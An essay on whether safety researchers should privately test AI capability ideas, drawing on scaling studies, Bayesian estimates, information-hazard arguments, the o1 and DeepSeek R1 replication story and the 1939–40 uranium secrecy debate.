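Gundlach and colleagues measured this gain for many of the innovations that improved language models over the past decade. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. Someone with ten untested ideas should therefore expect a smaller combined gain than the product of their separate gains, even if every idea works.

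The big exception was the Transformer. Before it, most language models used a design called an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of between about 2 and 29 million parameters. To match the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly one second of an H100's peak output, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extrapolated these results to the amount of compute developers were using in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and estimated that an LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

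Simple algebra shows how a gain can grow like this. Suppose that with compute *C*, the old method's loss above the minimum is *k*/*C*ᵘ and the new method's is *m*/*C*ᵛ. To match the old method, the new one needs compute proportional to *C* to the power *u*/*v*, so its gain is proportional to *C* to the power 1 − *u*/*v*. If *u* and *v* are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, and a small test measures it correctly. If *v* is larger, the gain keeps growing. If *u*/*v* were 0.8, an invented figure, the gain would become ten times as large whenever compute grew by a factor of 100,000. Nearly everyone would discard an idea that needed twice as much compute as the old method in a small test, but at the larger scale this one would be five times as efficient.

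Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that such ideas may exist, though they did not find one. The Transformer was not an example, since it was already well ahead in their smallest comparison. Part of that lead came from later refinements, so the original 2017 design would have looked less impressive. A careful small test would probably still have shown that it was better than most ideas, but would have badly underestimated by how much. The figure of 77 is also uncertain, because it comes from extending a curve and few people have studied how best to tune large LSTMs. The broad conclusion doesn't depend on this one experiment, however, since earlier estimates of the gain that the team cites range from 20 to 60.

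A researcher can look for this kind of growth by testing at several sizes. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize academics for often comparing designs at only one small size, and propose using five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. In the cheapest version, the researcher trains one model at each budget with the old design's settings. The five runs need 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour, they take about 100 hours and cost $200. In the most thorough version, the researcher also varies the model size, learning rate and batch size, which can take 64 to 96 runs at each budget and cost $13,000 to $19,000 at the same prices. An individual can easily afford the cheapest version, but risks missing a good idea by using the old design's settings.

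### What people have discovered with little compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 GPUs.

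Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, a researcher could now repeat them in 28 hours on one H100, for less than $60. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. A developer can check those by comparing the outputs, though some still need many chips at once. For the other innovations, the compute used per innovation has grown about two and a half times a year, so the older examples understate how much compute discovery takes now.

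Barnett recognises that counting only published successes limits the finding. The estimates leave out the failed attempts before each success, which go unreported and may have used far more compute. They also leave out much of the later work of checking that an idea still helped in bigger models. The Transformer's inventors did not yet know, after their $60 worth of experiments, what it would do at a thousand times the scale.

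Barnett started from important ideas and asked how many had begun with small experiments, but a researcher deciding whether to run a private test needs to know how many ideas that pass a small experiment become important. Suppose that 18 of Barnett's 36 ideas came from small experiments, and that another 1,782 ideas passed equally small experiments but no developer ever used them. Then only 1% of the ideas that passed a small experiment became important, even though half of the important ideas began with one. Nobody knows the real number of unused ideas. The developers who might know rarely publish what they tried and abandoned, as *ArchSpace* points out.

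The catalogue does show that one person with a modest budget can make a discovery that ends up in the most capable models.

### Ideas that start from a finished model

The examples so far have mostly been about pretraining, where a researcher can't afford to test an idea at full scale. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to make it more useful, including RLHF and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A researcher can download a capable open model and try a post-training idea on it. If the goal is to improve models of that size, the researcher doesn't need to extrapolate. The evidence is mixed on whether such results carry over to the largest models.

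*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared post-training methods on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, a method called SimPO scored 38.7% on a set of school maths problems, the lowest of the main alternatives. At 7 billion it scored 85.8%, the highest of the five methods Li ran at that size. Li also tried 20 variants of a popular method called DPO at 1.5 billion, and none was significantly better than the original. Together, the experiments took about 235 hours of H100 time, or about $470 at $2 an hour.

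The reversal comes from one family of models and mainly one test. The method that did best at 1.5 billion parameters was missing from the comparison at 7 billion. Part of SimPO's gain at the larger size came from answering in the format the grading program expected. The result is a good reason to distrust a ranking from one small model, but it is weak evidence that rankings usually reverse.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of reinforcement learning, which used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off as it approached a ceiling. A training recipe that improves quickly can have a lower ceiling than one that improves slowly, so the recipe that looks better in a short test can be worse in a long one. One fix, calculating the last layer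 with higher numerical precision, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved.

The team could predict the later part of the curve from the earlier part, at least for stable recipes. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. That doubling is much smaller than the jump from a hobbyist's experiment to a lab's. They also usually left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including them made the fits unstable. Even at $2 an hour, a researcher would spend about $3,000 before reaching the part of the curve useful for prediction, and the team's processors were newer and more expensive than H100s.

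Other work suggests that developers can often use small experiments to predict how one well-behaved training recipe will improve with more compute, but that choosing between recipes with a small test is much riskier. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a formula that predicted how efficiently larger language models would learn mathematics. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and predicted their performance with up to 100 times more compute. But in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and the team argued against expecting scaling laws in every environment. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the settings that mattered most, such as the learning rate, carried over worst from a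 small model to a larger one.

Agent software is the program around a model that gives it tools and a memory, splits up its tasks, or gets several copies to check each other's work. A researcher can test a new version by connecting it to the best commercially available model and comparing its scores with the old version's. This tests the idea on the system it is meant to improve, so the researcher doesn't have to extrapolate from a smaller model. The scores are still noisy, and the researcher may still be tempted to polish the new version more than the old one. The result may also go out of date, because the next model might do the same thing without help.

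This makes a success with agent software more convincing than a success in pretraining, and also more dangerous. A lab would still need to scale up a new network design, and the results could easily disappoint, whereas agent software that works is almost a finished product. It can also directly make AI systems better at acting on their own over long periods, which forum participants named as one of the worst kinds of success. If Donald's alarm works on a trained classifier without retraining, as the activation-shaping method does, Donald could test it at full scale too.

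### Agents as experimenters

A test takes the researcher's time as well as compute, and AI agents are reducing the time needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

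Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over to agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) adds that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, twelve times the cost of the cheap five-run ladder.

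These figures come from one company's internal work, and a test on a tiny model is simpler than most of what its researchers do. They still suggest that someone with an idea and a few hundred dollars could soon have an agent write the code, run 256 combinations of settings overnight and plot the curves. An agent will do the repetitive work of tuning, so poor tuning, the most common cause of false results, may become less common. But a hidden bug can also produce false results, and a researcher who hasn't written the code is less likely to notice it.

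People also tend to run more tests when each one takes little time and compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as agent use and compute supply grew. Someone who used to test one idea a month might test fifty. If most of those ideas don't work, many of the apparent successes will be false positives.

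### How far a result should change the researcher's mind

Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier probability with new evidence, makes this precise. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 5% of a researcher's ideas would work at full scale, and that 70% of those ideas pass the small test, along with 10% of the ideas that wouldn't work.

Out of 1,000 such ideas, 50 would work and 950 would not. The test gives positive results for 35 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, 130 in total. Only 35 of those 130 ideas work, so a positive result raises the probability that an idea works from 5% to about 27%. The other 870 results are negative, and 15 of them are for ideas that work, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 1.7%.

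The answer depends heavily on how good the test is and which ideas the researcher brings to it:

| Invented assumptions | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 27% | 1.7% |
| Better tuning of the old method cuts false approvals to 2% | 65% | 1.6% |
| Only 1% of the ideas would work | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| The test detects only 30% of working ideas | 14% | 3.9% |

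Tuning the old method better makes a positive result much more trustworthy but barely affects how far a negative one can be trusted. To make a negative result more reassuring, the researcher has to tune the new method properly and test it at more than one size, so that the experiment misses fewer good ideas.

Repeating the test helps only if the second test can fail for different reasons. With the original numbers, a second positive result would raise the probability from 27% to 72% if the two tests' errors were independent. But if the first success came from a badly tuned comparison, repeating that comparison will produce the same success.

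The example also treats every working idea as equally important, but the ideas whose benefits grow with scale are both the most important and the easiest for a small experiment to miss. Suppose 10 of the 50 working ideas are of this kind, and the test detects 3 of them and 32 of the other 40. It still detects 70% overall. A negative result then lowers the chance that an idea works at all from 5% to 1.7%, but it lowers the chance that the idea is one of those 10 only from 1% to 0.8%.

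Testing on models of several sizes would catch more of the ideas whose gains grow with scale, because the researcher could see the gain increase from one size to the next. It would also produce measurements of that trend, which would interest a lab far more than one good result on a laptop.

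## How a demonstrated result differs from a speculation

A successful test adds more than measurements to an untested idea. Bostrom distinguished between the dangers that come from ideas, from details and from attention, and his distinctions help to show what else a test adds.

### Ideas, data and attention

An idea hazard is a risk that comes from spreading a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, since a well-prepared developer could work out the rest. He added that merely showing something is possible can make someone else more likely to try it and succeed.

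A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Even a single number can be hazardous, which is why physicists in 1940 withheld a measurement of carbon. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a powerful idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which to try, so hearing which ones worry experts helps them choose.

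Suppose a researcher thinks a new learning rate schedule would make language models cheaper to train. Before the test, a stranger who read the researcher's notes would find only an argument for the idea. After a successful test, the stranger would also learn that the idea worked, which is part of the idea hazard. The notes would now include the exact formula, the settings that failed, the fix for a bug that took two days to find, and the loss at several model sizes, all of which are data hazards. The test creates an attention hazard once a colleague hears about it, even if all they hear is "I got a 30% speedup".

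Details can be dangerous without the idea behind them. A forum post about biological risks, *we summarized the top info hazard articles*, separately lists the danger of a careless person getting implementation details but no original idea. The post also warns that harmless information can become dangerous as technology advances. A researcher's code might be useless to most people this year because they can't afford to run it at scale, but useful in three years when they can.

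Attempts at secrecy can draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who deletes an old forum post the day after getting a good result may make readers curious in the same way.

Safety researchers disagree about how much attention matters once an idea is public. Leake argued that being "already out there" is a matter of degree. She wrote that if a ship has 85% sailed, people shouldn't bring that up to 87%, and that labelling an idea as frightening still tells readers it is powerful. The post that opened Donald's thread argued instead that people can usually discuss an old idea again safely, unless they have a very large following, because an idea that hasn't caught on yet probably isn't the sort that spreads.

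The second view is reasonable for ideas that nobody has tested. But an idea may have failed to catch on because nobody had shown that it worked, and a good result would change that. Someone who tests a forgotten idea from a ten-year-old paper therefore can't assume the result is safe to share just because the idea is obscure.

### Knowing which ideas are correct

leogao's reply to Leake explains why a result matters so much. People in machine learning hear far more ideas than they can try, so they learn to ignore any that lack strong experimental evidence or the support of a highly respected researcher. Even a person who tries hard to convince them will usually fail without a record of being right, because everyone already has a favourite plan for reaching AGI and is busy promoting it. In leogao's view the valuable thing is "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct".

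Knowing which idea works can save a developer nearly all the cost of searching for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each idea has a 1% chance of working and a $200 experiment settles whether it does. A developer who tests ideas one by one will need 100 experiments on average to find a good one, at a cost of $20,000, while a developer who already knows which idea is good can confirm it for $200. If only a thorough $16,000 experiment settles the matter, the search costs $1.6 million on average, compared with $16,000 to confirm a known idea.

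leogao made this point to defend open discussion, but it is also a reason to be wary of private tests. If untested ideas are plentiful and knowledge of which ones work is scarce, then a researcher who tests an idea is producing the scarce part. It would be inconsistent to argue that ideas are harmless to discuss because they have no evidence behind them, and also that gathering the evidence adds no danger. leogao did not make this mistake. The reply explicitly left out alignment researchers who work directly on capability, and said that they shouldn't.

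A small test provides only some of this knowledge. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a positive result from a small experiment raised the probability that an idea works at full scale from 5% to 27%. If a lab could be certain only by trying an idea at full scale, it would need about 20 attempts to find a working idea among untested ones, but only about 4 among ideas that had passed the small test. A full-scale attempt can cost millions of dollars, so even an unreliable result could be worth a lot to a lab that believed it.

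The lab would have to believe the result, though. An outsider who only says that an idea works is about as convincing as one with an untested idea. With the code and measurements, a sceptical engineer can check the claim by rerunning the experiment in an afternoon. The researcher's files are therefore more dangerous than the researcher's opinion, at least if the researcher isn't well known.

### The "Nobody Cares" argument

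The post that opened Donald's thread gave a more general reason to think speculation is safe, the "Nobody Cares" model. A typical paper is almost never cited except by its own authors, and nobody tries to use it. Most theoretical ideas do little in practice. Those that work often need months of effort, further insights and supporting tools that may not exist yet. Practitioners know this, so they wait for evidence that an idea works before they pay attention.

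The author thought that a reputation for interesting work or a "flashy demo" overcomes this indifference. A demo shows that someone has already done the hard work of making the theory useful. In the author's view, a researcher with neither could write freely about most alignment theory because the work would spread very slowly or not at all.

One commenter objected that under this policy, a safety researcher might publish one harmless-looking result after another until a new insight combined them into an obvious advance in capability. The researcher would keep that insight secret, but 95% of what anyone needed would already be public, and somebody else could supply the rest.

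In reply, the author guessed that publishing 95% of the insights would shorten the average time until an outsider implemented the idea by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them without a flashy demo would shorten it by perhaps 20%. The author compared the ideas to a software library. If the library is 95% complete and nobody uses it, a programmer who needs the same function will quite likely start from scratch. Even if it is finished, few people will find it without a demonstration.

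If an outsider would otherwise have taken ten years, these guesses imply that partial publication would cut that to nine years and full publication to eight. The last 5% of the insights would then save as much time as the other 95%, which is plausible if readers can't tell what the pieces are for until they see them together. But two years is a very large effect for anyone who values each month of delay, so even these reassuring guesses don't justify publishing an important capability idea, and the author didn't think they did. The author wanted nobody to publicly try research that could directly advance capability, and would consider telling no one about it at all.

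The guesses have no data behind them, and the author admitted to having little confidence in the whole analysis. The author also didn't estimate how much sooner an outsider would succeed after seeing a demonstration, which is the number that would matter most to Donald. The model implies that this number is much more than 20%.

A private test isn't a flashy demo as long as it stays private. But a researcher who relies on being obscure has to stay that way. If they later become famous or show off something impressive, people will go back and read their old posts. A private success makes this more likely because it gives the researcher something impressive to show, so it can make work they published years earlier, when nobody was paying attention, more dangerous.

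### Readers who don't need a demonstration

A commenter called Byrnes objected that the model describes the wrong audience. He was worried about the few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before it arrives, not the many ordinary practitioners who follow whatever is popular. In his analogy, a pioneer is trying to build the first rocket and needs better heat-resistant tiles, while everyone else is watching two companies compete to build the fastest train. The pioneer ignores the news about trains and searches the obscure literature on tiles.

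The post's author accepted this. So few people did technical work on abstraction, the author's subject, that anyone looking for it could easily find the author's posts. The author also expected a pioneer to recognise a useful theory after spending a few days on it, even without a demonstration. The author concluded that "nobody cares" is a weaker defence against pioneers than against most people.

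If Byrnes is right, an untested idea is already dangerous when the right person reads it, and a test adds less to that danger than leogao's argument suggests. But a pioneer who sees that an idea is relevant still doesn't know whether it is correct. Someone building a rocket can see at once that a paper on heat-resistant tiles is relevant, but still has to test the tiles in a furnace. Experts have been poor at predicting which deep learning ideas would work, so a result should save a pioneer some time too, though less than it saves other people, because the pioneer was going to run the experiment anyway.

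AI systems can also read things that no human would bother with. Another commenter pointed out that the "Nobody Cares" model fails for text that ends up in an AI system's training data, since the system "does have time to look at everything you write". The commenter thought this was mostly good because it could help AI systems do alignment research, while the post's author thought the effect was too small to worry about.

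The participants were discussing future systems, but agents can now do much routine research. A lab could have agents collect a thousand training ideas from papers and forums and run a $200 test of each, for $200,000. This would weaken the protection that leogao and the post's author described, because both assumed that nobody has time to try most ideas. Cheap tests also make a private success less valuable to others. If a lab can find out for $200 whether an idea works, the researcher's result saves the lab $200, plus whatever it would have cost to notice the idea. A result that took months of difficult engineering would save far more.

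### What a failed test gives away

A failed test also carries some hazard, because other people can learn from it where not to look. Bostrom wrote that an adversary faces "a vast search task", and a developer looking for a better training method has a similar problem. Suppose exactly one of a hundred plausible changes works and the developer tries them in random order. Finding it will take about 50 tests on average, or about 25 if someone has already published 50 failures. A single published failure saves the developer about half a test on average, far less than a published success, which saves nearly all the tests.

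A researcher who mentions that one idea didn't work does very little harm, and may spare another safety researcher a wasted week. The risk is greater when someone has an agent test hundreds of ideas and posts every failure. It also depends on what other people would have tried, because learning that an idea fails saves no time if no developer would have considered it.

A mistaken negative result can steer people away from a good idea. A commenter in Donald's thread quoted a story about stomach research from a writer named Cochran. Around 1940, some researchers suspected that a spiral bacterium caused duodenal ulcers, and some doctors were already treating ulcers with early antibiotics, apparently with success. A famous pathologist offered to settle the question, but he used the wrong stains, saw no bacteria and buried the hypothesis for 40 years. Cochran joked that a government could hide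 a breakthrough by having an authority write a review that dismissed it.

A hobbyist's failed experiment has little authority, so it is unlikely to stop others from pursuing an idea for long. A researcher who published a negative result they knew was doubtful, hoping to mislead AI labs, would also mislead safety researchers and lose their trust.

Another problem with publishing only the failures is that when a researcher who has always reported results says nothing about an idea, attentive readers can guess that it worked. Someone who plans to test several ideas therefore needs to decide beforehand whether to report any of the results, because each failure will seem harmless to report on its own.

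### A known worry becomes a computed result

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, describes how researchers turned a worry about misuse into a demonstrated result and then had to decide how much to disclose. Urbina worked for a small company that used AI to design medicines, and its software predicted which molecules would be toxic so that chemists could avoid them. When the organisers of a Swiss conference asked the company to speak about misuse, the team used the software to look for toxic molecules rather than avoid them. Within hours they had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons.

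Before the experiment, anyone who thought about it could have seen that software for avoiding poisons might help someone find them. The experiment showed that a small company could do this quickly with tools it already had. The list also included known weapons, which gave people a reason to take the unfamiliar molecules seriously. In Bostrom's terms, the team published the idea and drew attention to it, but withheld the most dangerous data.

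The demonstration was narrower than some people feared. The team made none of the molecules, and predicting by computer that a substance is toxic falls far short of producing a weapon. Small AI experiments are similarly limited, since achieving a lower loss in a tiny model is still far from building a more capable system.

In return for the added risk, Urbina's team warned people who could act, such as chemical suppliers, software companies and governments. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It argues that developers and policymakers need the results to decide whether to train or release a model, but acknowledges that such work could cause unintended harm.

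This justification doesn't carry over easily to a private capability experiment. If the researcher keeps the result secret, nobody else is warned, so the experiment helps only if it changes what the researcher does. Even if the researcher did warn someone, it is hard to see how a government would defend against a cheaper way to train language models. On the other hand, a private test avoids publicity, which was the largest hazard that Urbina's team chose to create.

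### Reasoning models

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the best recent example of AI developers learning that something works without learning exactly how. At the start of 2024, the teams building large models were still concentrating on bigger pretraining runs (Weaxs, 2025, *A Brief Look at Chain of Thought and Reinforcement Learning*). In September, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the training beyond this general description, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

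In January 2025, about four months later, two Chinese companies described their own reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI published a report on Kimi k1.5.

Some evidence suggests that o1's success helped other developers. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that earlier published work on scaling up reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. The idea was therefore public, but the literature gave little reason to spend a large budget on it until o1 succeeded. This is what leogao's argument predicts, since developers had plenty of ideas for improving reasoning but didn't know which one would work.

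But the speed of the replication doesn't prove that the news caused it. By February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. Two companies might also have succeeded in the same month because their pretrained models had become good enough for the method to work. If so, they would have succeeded without OpenAI, though perhaps later.

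Besides showing that o1 worked, OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning and chains of thought in its description of the model and published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. Anyone could pay to use o1. Some researchers gave it difficult problems, collected long chains of reasoning and trained their own models on them, which let them copy some of its ability without discovering how OpenAI had produced it. A researcher who keeps a successful experiment private gives outsiders no such information and no model to copy.

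Developers who knew that o1 worked still had to find a method. Two popular guesses were to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or to have the model search through many possible next steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported them as unsuccessful, which saved other teams some effort, though it cautioned that they might still work. *deepseek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025) explains that DeepSeek found reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples to start from, could produce strong reasoning in a version called R1-Zero. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a small set of examples and further stages of training to make R1.

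DeepSeek published its method along with the model, and within days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model for under $30. Their task was a simple number puzzle, which is far easier than matching o1, so their replication isn't directly comparable to DeepSeek's. Still, a well-funded company needed months to build a competitive model after OpenAI's announcement, while DeepSeek's details let a student study the method almost at once.

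The most likely explanation is that o1 moved people and money towards an approach that several teams were already exploring, and saved those teams months rather than years. Nobody can measure the time saved, because nobody knows when DeepSeek would have released R1 if OpenAI had said nothing.

OpenAI's reputation must have contributed as well. leogao thought developers take an idea seriously when it has strong evidence or a respected supporter, and o1 had both. An unknown researcher with a good result from a ten-million-parameter model has weak evidence and no reputation, so a rumour of the result would probably persuade very few people. The same rumour about a researcher the labs already respect could lead one of them to run the experiment.

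## The uranium experiments of 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists at Columbia University in New York ran experiments to find out whether uranium could release energy on a huge scale. Some of them wanted to keep the result from Nazi Germany. This is the best-documented case of scientists testing a dangerous idea while trying to hide the answer, because many of their letters and cables survive and historians can follow the argument over secrecy almost day by day.

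When a neutron (one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei) hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy and more neutrons. This is called fission. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release neutrons of their own, the result is a chain reaction.

The number of neutrons per fission was decisive because many neutrons escape, or a nucleus absorbs them without splitting. If each fission releases *n* neutrons, at least one in *n* must cause another fission, or the reaction dies out. With one neutron per fission, every neutron would have to cause another fission; with two, half would; and with 3.5, about 29% would.

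### Szilard, Fermi and the meaning of "conservative"

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right that the mechanisms he had in mind at the time would not work.

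Szilard's own experiments then misled him. He tested elements that behaved oddly under neutrons, and the behavior of the last one, indium, turned out to have an ordinary explanation. That result was correct, but Szilard took it to rule out the whole idea. He recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940*, a set of drafts for his memoirs, that he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. His letter was dated 21 December 1938. Within weeks he heard that two chemists in Berlin had split uranium, which he had not yet tested.

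Szilard now wanted to keep any work on chain reactions secret from the Germans. He had their colleague Isidor Rabi raise this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's recollection that the two men rarely disagreed about science but always disagreed about "principles of action" as war approached.

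Both meanings of "conservative" are reasonable, because Fermi did not want to make a fuss over something that probably wouldn't work, and Szilard did not want to be unprepared if it did. A safety researcher who treats an untested capability idea as dangerous is being conservative in Szilard's sense, and one who discusses it casually because most ideas fail is being conservative in Fermi's. Neither physicist thought that being conservative meant not doing the experiment.

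### An afternoon's measurement

Szilard had no job, and he needed radium for his neutron source. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz. He rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England.

Radium inside beryllium produces slow neutrons, which can split uranium, so any fast neutrons would have to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn put uranium next to the source and saw fast neutrons within an afternoon. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* quotes his recollection that he had little doubt that night that the world "was headed for grief". Fermi's group had been working on a different experiment with a less suitable source. They borrowed Szilard's and found the neutrons too.

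The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their estimate made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, tried to persuade Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

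### Joliot publishes

On 2 February Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was the other obvious place for this experiment. He warned Joliot about bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the plan, and in mid-March they reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

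Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and that if Columbia held back, Joliot would eventually have to cooperate because the Americans could read his results but he couldn't read theirs. On 31 March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

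The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep such a secret. The French were the only ones who had not yet agreed.

According to Weart, Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science. His group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and expected others to break the agreement. As far as the French knew, the plan came entirely from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly treated their March discovery as a confirmation of work in Washington. In early April, Joliot cabled that he favoured publishing.

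George Pegram, who had to decide for the department at Columbia, then released the papers. According to Szilard, a misunderstanding influenced that decision. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard had told Goldhaber about them in confidence, and Goldhaber had mentioned them to Rabi only because Rabi was part of the Columbia group.

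On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army. Weart credits the French paper with starting official research programmes in both countries.

Later work suggests that the April estimate probably strengthened an interest that already existed in Germany. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, report that the head of army weapons research told his staff in March, after the first French paper, to collect everything published on fission. They date the meeting that followed Joos's letter to 24 April, only two days after the second paper appeared. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*,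 puts a secret German meeting on 29 April, which would leave more time for the paper to have had an effect, but the army's interest came before both dates.

The French estimate was also too high. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives it as 3.5, one more than the accepted value (Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). It alarmed governments more than the cautious figure from Columbia did, although it was about twice as far from the accepted value. People act on the number reported to them, so an experimenter who overstates a result can cause more trouble than one who gets it right.

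### The water experiment

In the spring of 1939, Szilard and Fermi worked with Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, on a system of uranium and water. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. The three found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and took this to mean that uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction.

Then George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them they were wrong because the water absorbed neutrons too. They could reduce that loss by using less water, but then the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. They had measured a real surplus, but only for the uranium, and a chain reaction needs one for the whole system.

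This false positive differs from the ones that badly tuned comparisons produce in AI research, because the physicists measured correctly but misinterpreted the result. A machine-learning researcher could do the same with a method that lowers the loss per training step but makes each step so slow that the total compute goes up. Repeating the uranium experiment would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have shown the same surplus. Szilard and Fermi learned of the mistake from a visiting physicist who had not worked on the experiment. A researcher who tells nobody about an experiment can't be corrected this way.

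Placzek suggested replacing water with helium, an idea Fermi found funny. Szilard began to think about graphite, a form of carbon, and by July his calculations looked promising. He wanted to build something large at once, but Fermi was in no hurry. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and April 1940.

In February 1940, Szilard wrote a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it yet. Although he cared more about secrecy than any other physicist, he was prepared to publish the paper to get the work moving, and he used it as a threat. Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about uranium the previous summer, now wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government showed no interest.

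### The carbon measurement

The plan depended on how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Physicists express this as a target area, measured in millibarns, and a smaller area means fewer lost neutrons. In April 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured the area for carbon using about four tons of graphite and got 3.0 millibarns, a very promising result for a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the number secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard this time, and Fermi did not publish the result.

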